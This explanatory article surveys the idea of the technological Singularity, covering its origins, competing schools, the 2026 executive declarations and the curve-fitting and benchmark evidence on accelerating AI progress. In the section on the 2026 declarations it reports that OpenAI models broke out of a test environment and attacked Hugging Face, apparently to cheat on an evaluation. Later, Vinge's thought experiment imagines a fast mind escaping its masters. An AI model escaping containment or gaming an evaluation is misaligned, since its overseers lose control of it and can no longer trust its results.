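# The Singularity: what the idea claims, and why many people find it hard to imagine

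## What people mean by the Singularity

The Singularity is a hypothesised transformation of human affairs by accelerating technology and greater-than-human intelligence. Most people who use the word expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a change so large that present ways of understanding the world stop working. The idea goes back to the 1950s and got its present name in the 1980s. For most of the time since, mainly science fiction writers, futurists and a few researchers discussed it. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that it had begun.

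In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite answers. In both cases, a rule that worked up to some point fails there. Writers on technology borrowed the word, but they disagree about which rule fails and why, so it now covers several different claims.

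### From an obituary to a bestseller

The earliest known use of the word "singularity" for technology is in one sentence of Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and pioneered computing, and who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

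The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, written after his friend von Neumann's death, though later writers often credit it to von Neumann. The summary doesn't make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, rather than settling towards one value or growing steadily to infinity. Both men would have known this, but one sentence is too little to show that either meant the term strictly. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, and the preceding sentence in the obituary is about von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science.

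In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". Most writers now call the kind of machine he imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

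Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well. He declined to speculate about the machines it would go on to design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). So the idea that people cannot imagine this future appeared early, as a passing remark.

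Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made that remark central to the idea. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he said that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impossible to see into as a black hole, and the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". He had met this problem in writing fiction, where a novelist who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war before then to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

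Ten years later, Vinge gave the fuller version at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the text that most later discussion goes back to, gives the cause as the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence" and lists four ways this might happen. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Only the first is AI in the usual sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier. Whichever came first, the Singularity would be the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

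Vinge found Ulam's obituary of von Neumann while looking for precursors to his own idea. He thought von Neumann seemed to mean "normal progress", without any superhuman intellect. Vinge considered that intellect the essence of the Singularity, since without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs. In the 2001 interview, he granted that he and von Neumann both expected a situation nobody could know in advance, but for different reasons. The difference matters because slower progress or better forecasting might solve the problem if it comes from sheer speed, but neither would obviously help if something smarter than people is making the decisions.

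The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *Welcome to the singularity* by Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea the claim that people would go beyond the limits of their own bodies and brains and merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain implants. Vinge had listed close links with computers as only one possible cause of the Singularity, but Kurzweil made the merger its outcome, and he used charts of exponential growth to argue his case and predict a date. He was also more optimistic, promising an enlargement of human life where Vinge had announced the end of the human era and named extinction as one possibility.

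### Three schools, each with a modest and a bold version

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was annoyed enough to write a short post to separate them. He published it on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a non-profit he had helped to found. He identified three schools of thought and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

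Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its proponents argue that the recent past is a poor guide because technological advances speed up later ones. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. In the strong version of the argument, this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters could predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

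Yudkowsky named Vinge's school after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that no light can escape. The core claim of the event horizon thesis is that humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years and have produced all its technology, so a world with cleverer minds will differ in kind from anything before and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well. By the same reasoning, anyone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be as clever as that mind.

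The third school, the intelligence explosion, is Good's view and also Yudkowsky's. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers find better ways to make designers smarter. The strong claim is that if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

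A person can hold all three core claims at once, and each makes the others easier to believe. If technological progress is speeding up, tools that improve intelligence will arrive sooner. People who use those tools will then build the next technology faster, and the world they build will be less like the old one. A person can accept all this without naming a date or giving up on forecasting.

The strong claims contradict one another, as Yudkowsky showed with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. Suppose a forecaster in 2007 extends that curve to 2099, which gives 46 doublings, or a factor of about 70 trillion, and then describes what people will do with so much computing power. This is the strong form of accelerating change. But the forecast runs past the point at which minds smarter than humans arrive. If the strong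 event horizon claim is right, the forecast is worthless from then on, because nobody can predict what such minds will do. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, the forecast is far too low, because faster minds would be designing the chips and progress would outrun the old curve.

The two remaining strong claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky's example does not cover this. Anyone who says that self-improving minds will quickly become more intelligent until they reach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. One way to resolve the conflict is to weaken one of the claims. A forecaster might predict when the horizon will arrive but not what lies beyond it, or might predict only the general direction of events, much as a beginner can be sure that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict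 any of its moves.

The scheme is more useful for classifying claims than people. *The Coming Technological Singularity* combines all three schools. It starts with the acceleration of progress, moves on to intelligent machines that create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and then comes to the unknowable. Kurzweil is also hard to classify. Yudkowsky groups him with the people who trust smooth curves, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's Singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Five years after Yudkowsky's post, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the institute whose blog had published it, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events.

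Yudkowsky also rejected some definitions of the Singularity. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists most active in the 1990s, had defined it as the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what was supposed to follow from that. In his view, a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and this definition only labeled a point on a graph.

One popular sense of the word is missing from his list, though it had been around for years. According to SF Dictionary, a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog* uses "the Singularity" for a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. This sense is close to accelerating change in its core form, but it focuses on the person trying to follow the technology. Failing to keep up is also much milder than Vinge's blindness, since a reader who is a thousand books behind could still understand any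 one of them.

### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, posted in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. He gave no reason in either post and named no sign to look for, so it is hard to assign them to any of the three schools. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to someone who had listed recent AI advances. The list included an incident from a few days earlier, in which models from the AI company OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk may have meant a loss of control, or only fast progress.

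Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In May, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning that we are approaching it but have not reached it. The phrase best fits the core form of accelerating change, although a believer in any of the three schools could have used it.

The statement that drew the most attention came in July from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast. "This is the moment." Altman had written about what he meant in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which used the image of an event horizon already crossed but described a gradual process, with each new capability soon becoming routine. That is a mild form of accelerating change. It is certainly not Vinge's thesis, because Altman went on to call what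 is coming "hugely positive, awesome for the world", and if the strong event horizon claim were true, nobody could know that. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change is gradual, with people still in charge and daily life looking normal throughout, any new AI capability may pass for a sign that the Singularity is here.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January, though they also called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports that since January the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled, new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50 per cent more than its counterpart in 2025 had at the same stage. These figures fit the core form of accelerating change, but they are weak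 evidence of minds cleverer than human, because a cheap and very useful tool in the hands of ordinary founders would produce the same pattern. An analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute gives some support to the tool explanation. It found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any change in the formation of larger ones.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had begun this year. He defined it as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to match, and credited the definition to Vinge. It sounds more like Stiegler than like the Vinge of 1993, who emphasized superhuman intellect and treated the faster pace as a consequence. Still, the definition fit that month fairly well. OpenAI had just published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model,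 which addressed more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs. They had fallen behind, but nobody had shown that they had lost the ability to understand what they were reading.

In late November, Kahn was still calling the Singularity a matter of interpretation. He defined it as a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up, which is similar to Clark's definition.

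The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written in the summer that the executives who announce the Singularity deserve no attention because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". That criticism is fair to Musk. It is less fair to Altman, who had published an essay, and Marcus made it before Clark's speech. Marcus also argued that on any version he could think of, "we just are not actually there yet", as The Week quotes him, because there is no age of abundance and people could still switch the systems off if they wanted to.

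Other sceptics use standards that do not always match the three schools either. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real Singularity would need an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. In the Hugging Face attack, the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. An intelligence explosion could in principle pass Yudkowsky's threshold and fail Jackson's, if the machines improved one another very quickly but stayed under human control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney doubt that human and machine intelligence can be compared on one scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, so to them there is "no single ladder" on which machines might overtake humans. If they are right, it still makes sense to define superintelligence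 as superiority in virtually all domains, but not to talk of a moment when AI "passes" human intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason why the argument over dates may never end. He told *Business Insider* that a person who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing anything, yet can never return. Vinge used the black hole to explain why people cannot see beyond the Singularity, whereas Bostrom used it to explain how they could pass the point of no return without noticing. Bostrom did not claim that this has happened. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI systems improving themselves, but noted that they do not go on learning from experience, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

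### What "I cannot imagine it" might mean

The word "Singularity" therefore refers to at least three claims, and anyone who says that it has arrived, or that it never will, ought to say which one they mean. The same care is needed when people say they cannot imagine what is coming, because those who have said so, from Good onwards, have not all meant the same thing.

When people say the future after the Singularity is hard to imagine, they sometimes mean that it is unpredictable. Good, for example, declined to guess at the design of later machines because he did not trust the guess he could have made. Others make the stronger claim that the future would be incomprehensible, so that people could not understand it even if someone explained it to them. Vinge's *Omni* piece, which describes a world beyond human understanding, comes close to this. People can also mean that no concrete image of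 the future comes to mind. When Vinge asked himself in 1993 what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he had "only analogies" to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

Some people accept the argument for the Singularity but still find it hard to believe. Altman described this in the July interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ten years earlier, Altman and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligent AI over lunch, and none of them expected to live to see it.

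## The claim that technological change speeds up

Accelerating change is the easiest to check of the three claims behind the Singularity, because it covers the past as well as the future, and people have been fitting curves to historical data for over a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

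### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known modern version is the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil derived from a general view of evolution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He starts from the premise that evolution speeds up because the methods produced by one stage become the tools for the next. He then counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he writes that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources and speeds up again.

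Kurzweil argued that when one method, which he called a paradigm, nears its limit, engineers move to another, and overall growth continues. Each paradigm improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, tracing an S-shaped curve. The usual objection is that growth eventually stops, as it does for rabbits that reach a new habitat and eat all the food, but he accepted this only for a single paradigm. By the time he wrote, computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He granted that matter and energy set some final limit on computation, but didn't expect this to constrain growth for a couple of centuries.

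His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. This figure doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He found similar exponential trends in computer memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of machines on the Internet.

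Kurzweil includes a short mathematical model with the plot. In the model, the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which produces what Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. (The final formula he prints grows more slowly, with time squared in the exponent, but his equations do support the claim.) The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, growth will be slower and may not be exponential.

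Kurzweil also uses a much broader measure, the overall rate of technical progress, which he says doubles every decade. This is the basis for his well-known estimate that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He appears to double the rate at the start of each decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. Smooth doubling would give about 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows how to measure "a year of progress".

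The argument is weakest where Kurzweil generalises from computing to technology as a whole. Anyone can check a plot of calculations per second per dollar, but there is no unit for the overall rate of progress. Kurzweil writes that his law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology" but can be measured precisely in information technologies, where growth has been fastest. Other fields have behaved differently. In the discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, one participant describes technology as many separate curves, and points out that the rapid rise in aerospace top speeds ended once people got into space, whereas DNA sequencing had recently sped up several-fold.

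Kurzweil would reply that information technology spreads into everything else. The Human Genome Project is a good example. Critics expected it to take thousands of years at its early scanning speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But each field would need its own evidence, which a graph of computer prices can't provide.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

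Most disagreement about accelerating change is over which of three curves history follows. All three come from the equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the size of whatever is growing and a is its growth rate. They differ in how a depends on N.

If the relative growth rate a stays constant, growth is exponential: N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size. If a rises in proportion to N, so that a = cN for some constant c, growth is hyperbolic: N = 1/(c(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. If a falls as N approaches a ceiling M, so that a = r(1 − N/M), growth is logistic: N = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling. The logistic curve is S-shaped, and some writers call it a sigmoid.

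The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and grow by about 10 per cent a year at first. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential: e^(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | Logistic: 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.1t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20 | no meaningful value | 17 |
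| 50 | 148 | no meaningful value | 60 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no meaningful value | 99.6 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years forever. Any stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length, so no date on it is special. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that the "knee" people often see, where the line seems to turn upwards, moves when the graph's vertical scale changes and disappears on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil agrees that his growth rates "remain finite" at all times, which is true even of double exponential growth. He gets his dates by comparing the curve with something else. In 2001, for example, he expected $1,000 of computing to match the combined power of all human brains around 2049.

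A hyperbolic curve does have a special date. In the table, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before year 10, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. After year 10 the formula gives negative numbers, which have no meaning for a population or a technology.

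No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that predicts a finite-time singularity must fail by the predicted date. Even a small change to the model can prevent the singularity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied hyperbolic growth in a model of software that helps to improve itself. They proved that a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, keeps growth finite on every date. Growth in the delayed model is still faster than exponential.

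### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. It is a well-known example of a finite-time singularity in human affairs, meaning that a quantity becomes infinite at a specific date.

They had a reason for expecting hyperbolic growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each additional fly makes life worse for the others and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at defending itself against nature, and its growth rate might rise with its size. The three researchers found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

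N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola in the table above. Its typical error was about 7 per cent over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. They put the uncertainty in the date of the blow-up at five and a half years either way. They also calculated that Napoleon, using the figures available in his time, would have got the date wrong by only about 30 years.

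| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population, approximate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the formula seemed to underestimate the world's population. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, about half-way to the date. The formula's curve then rose steeply, but the population did not keep up with it, and on the predicted date there were a little over eight billion people.

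According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted societies to hold their numbers steady by having smaller families. Still, the failure of the date shows that an extrapolation can go wrong even when it has an excellent record.

Checking the growth rate as well as the total can reveal sooner that a trend has broken. By 1980 the formula required population growth of 2.1 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 1.8 per cent. The population was still above the formula's figure because it had grown faster than required in the 1960s, and the slower growth took well over a decade to use up that lead.

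The margin of error for the date, five and a half years either way, didn't cover the possibility that growth wasn't hyperbolic. Even if it was, the data didn't fix the date very well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, suggests a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly different exponent that also fits reasonably well. It should also have been a warning that the original formula, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

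The formula also depended on a loop, described by Alexander (2019) in *1960*, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. The loop broke from the 1960s, when population growth slowed even though technology kept improving. People had the means to raise more children but chose to have fewer, long before the planet ran out of room. This is strong evidence against extending a hyperbola to its last few years, but weaker evidence against accelerating change in general, because technology might speed up for reasons unrelated to population. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers.

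### S-curves and milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks that all natural growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, or logistic curve. In his 2012 chapter, he calculated that an exponential and its matching logistic curve differ by 15 per cent only when the logistic has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. Until then, no one can tell them apart in noisy data. After that point, the logistic can grow only about sevenfold before reaching its ceiling, which Modis considers far too little for a Singularity.

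Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve takes over when the old one flattens. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. This is probably true in the end, and Kurzweil can accept it because he agrees that computation has a physical limit. They disagree mainly about how high the limit is, and fitting curves to past data is a poor way to estimate that.

Modis's own examples show how unreliable forecasts from logistic curves can be. When he fitted a curve to world population between 1900 and 2009, it was already flattening. When he fitted one to the last two thousand years, it reached a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. He also reported that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, and that it would level off at 33 per cent outside the US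 and the European Union. More than 90 per cent of Americans are now online, as are over two thirds of people worldwide. Modis had allowed that a new wave of growth might begin after a quiet decade, but in doing so he conceded a good part of Kurzweil's case.

The other main line of evidence is a list of major events. In a 2002 study, Modis took 28 milestones from thirteen sources, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the human genome. The gaps between them shrink sharply, and Kurzweil used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that change is accelerating. Modis returned to the list in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) to see what had happened since. He assumed that every milestone is equally important and divided that importance by the time until the next one, so shorter gaps count as faster change. An exponential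 curve and a logistic curve fit the results about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent point.

The exponential fit puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic fit puts the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis sees nothing since the 1990s comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that change is now at its peak and will soon slow down.

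This is evidence against one kind of acceleration, though not quite the kind Modis has in mind. In his fit, the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially, each a little less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur before about 2021. Over calendar time, the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, much like von Foerster's, and this prediction has failed in much the same way. Kurzweil's computing curve, which stays finite, could continue without any of those five milestones.

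The list is also too subjective to support either man. The first orangutans count for as much as the Industrial Revolution. Modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane are grouped as a single milestone, while the first flowering plants are a milestone on their own. People know about recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so almost any list will become crowded towards the end. People can also disagree about whether a milestone has occurred since 1995. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology might together count as the one due in 2033, but someone else could count several such advances from the past decade as milestones.

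Patent counts are also inconclusive. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) cites Huebner's argument that innovation is slowing, with patents in decline since the second half of the nineteenth century. That decline can only be relative to population, since the yearly totals have risen enormously.

### The evidence from AI

AI researchers have newer and much more careful measurements than a list of milestones. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

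The time horizon has since been doubling faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, although METR cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent in March after correcting its method. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated that the horizon for 80 per cent success was doubling every 4.2 months. On this measure, progress has been faster than a steady exponential, but two different slopes are not enough to fit a hyperbola. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* fitted one to world population in 1960, and population growth later slowed.

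In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued that the same data might show an S-curve. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had passed on 6 June 2025. Their fit minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's used its logarithm. Using the horizon itself gives most of the weight to the last few models, since an early model with a horizon of a few seconds can hardly affect the result. They acknowledged that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

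Later results don't support the June 2025 date. A sigmoid's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling. If growth had reached that point in June 2025, the ceiling could not be much more than twice the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later. METR's January table lists GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be around seven hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones, but both are well above seven hours.

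The same paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. The fitted sigmoids reach their inflection points in November 2024 for the language model and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Models released in early 2026 did better than both the forecast and the exponential, which counts against the fit, but they came too early to show whether progress would slow after July.

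Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem relevant to the argument between Kurzweil and Modis. If several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows a sigmoid that starts a little later than the one before, their product looks roughly exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. After the last one passes its inflection point, the product levels off. Kurzweil's theory predicts a smooth exponential in the past, but the same curve would also appear shortly before the breakthroughs stopped. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needs information about the next breakthrough, which the curve doesn't provide.

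METR's measurements can't currently settle the matter either, because its tasks are too short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If newer models do no better on these tasks, progress may have slowed, or the tasks may just be too easy to show further improvement.

Epoch AI, another research group, gets around part of this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Harder tests can be added as models master the old ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Since then it has gained about 15 points a year, and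 the step from GPT-5 to Astra was in line with that rate. The index therefore shows no slowdown yet in the summer of 2026, but a single model released three months after the supposed inflection point is a weak test. The steady gain also doesn't show whether capabilities are growing linearly or exponentially, because the size of a point depends on how Epoch built the scale.

Neither series measures technology in general, though it is easy to read them that way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's seven-month doubling to mean that AI systems become more than three times as capable every year, and would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. It adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But even on METR's own tasks, the doubling is in the length of job that a model finishes half the time. A model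 that can handle a two-hour programming job isn't twice as good at everything as one that can handle a one-hour job, and its score doesn't measure whether houses, drugs or power stations are improving faster than they used to.

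## The claim that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

Technological change will keep speeding up only if new breakthroughs keep arriving, and a curve fitted to past data can't show whether they will. According to the intelligence explosion thesis, these breakthroughs would come from machines that are better than people at designing machines.

### Faster minds and better minds

*Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of Vinge's symposium paper, describes two different ways a machine could surpass people. He called one of them "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Four years spent planning an escape would feel like about two minutes to the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find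 a way out.

"Strong superhumanity" means a better quality of thought. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. The dog could live through a thousand years in a short time, but Vinge plainly thought those years would not "add up to any human insight". He also thought that many people who speculate about superintelligence picture only the weak kind.

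Weak superhumanity might be enough to start an explosion. Engineers already design faster computers, so a sped-up engineer could do so too, though a sped-up dog never would. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though each would help the other. Much of the recent mathematical work is also about speed and efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out that economists who model the process often measure how much AI labour a given amount of computing can supply. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

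Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that there is no single scale on which machines might overtake people. Their objection applies mainly to the strong kind. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, a machine might be far ahead of people in some and far behind in others, and "more intelligent than any human" would have no clear meaning. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only one ability, which he calls G, rather than a general notion of intelligence. Any increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. His example is programming, and today the obvious candidate is skill at AI research.

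For the explosion to matter, increases in G must also improve some other ability that people care about, which Chalmers calls H. He thinks this is more plausible for skill at science than for the capacity to be happy. Ord gives a reason to doubt the connection in current AI systems. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code that has to pass a test. Without such a check, performance may level off however much computing power the system has. So machines might become superhuman at the parts of AI research that a program can score but remain mediocre at tasks such as judging which political compromise will hold.

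Chalmers answers this too, arguing that a machine that is bad at H might still be good at building one that is good at H. That is possible, but the first machine would need some way to recognise success, which these fields lack. His reply therefore saves the argument from the single-ladder objection but leaves it with a narrower conclusion.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Written out in steps, Good's argument runs as follows:

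1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine will therefore be better than any human being at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of that machine and of each one after it, so intelligence "explodes".

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, since a superb designer might still be unable to improve on a superb design. Chalmers fills the gap by arguing that if people built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can build a better machine than any they could build. If the first machine was the best they could build, it can therefore build one better than itself.

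Another gap in the argument is that Good compares his machine with any one person, "however clever", but thousands of people work on a modern AI system and draw on decades of research by others. A machine could outperform each of them and still achieve less than all of them together. The usual answer is that its owners could run many copies, so the argument then depends on how much the extra copies would contribute.

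Chalmers divides the road to superintelligence into three stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
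3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

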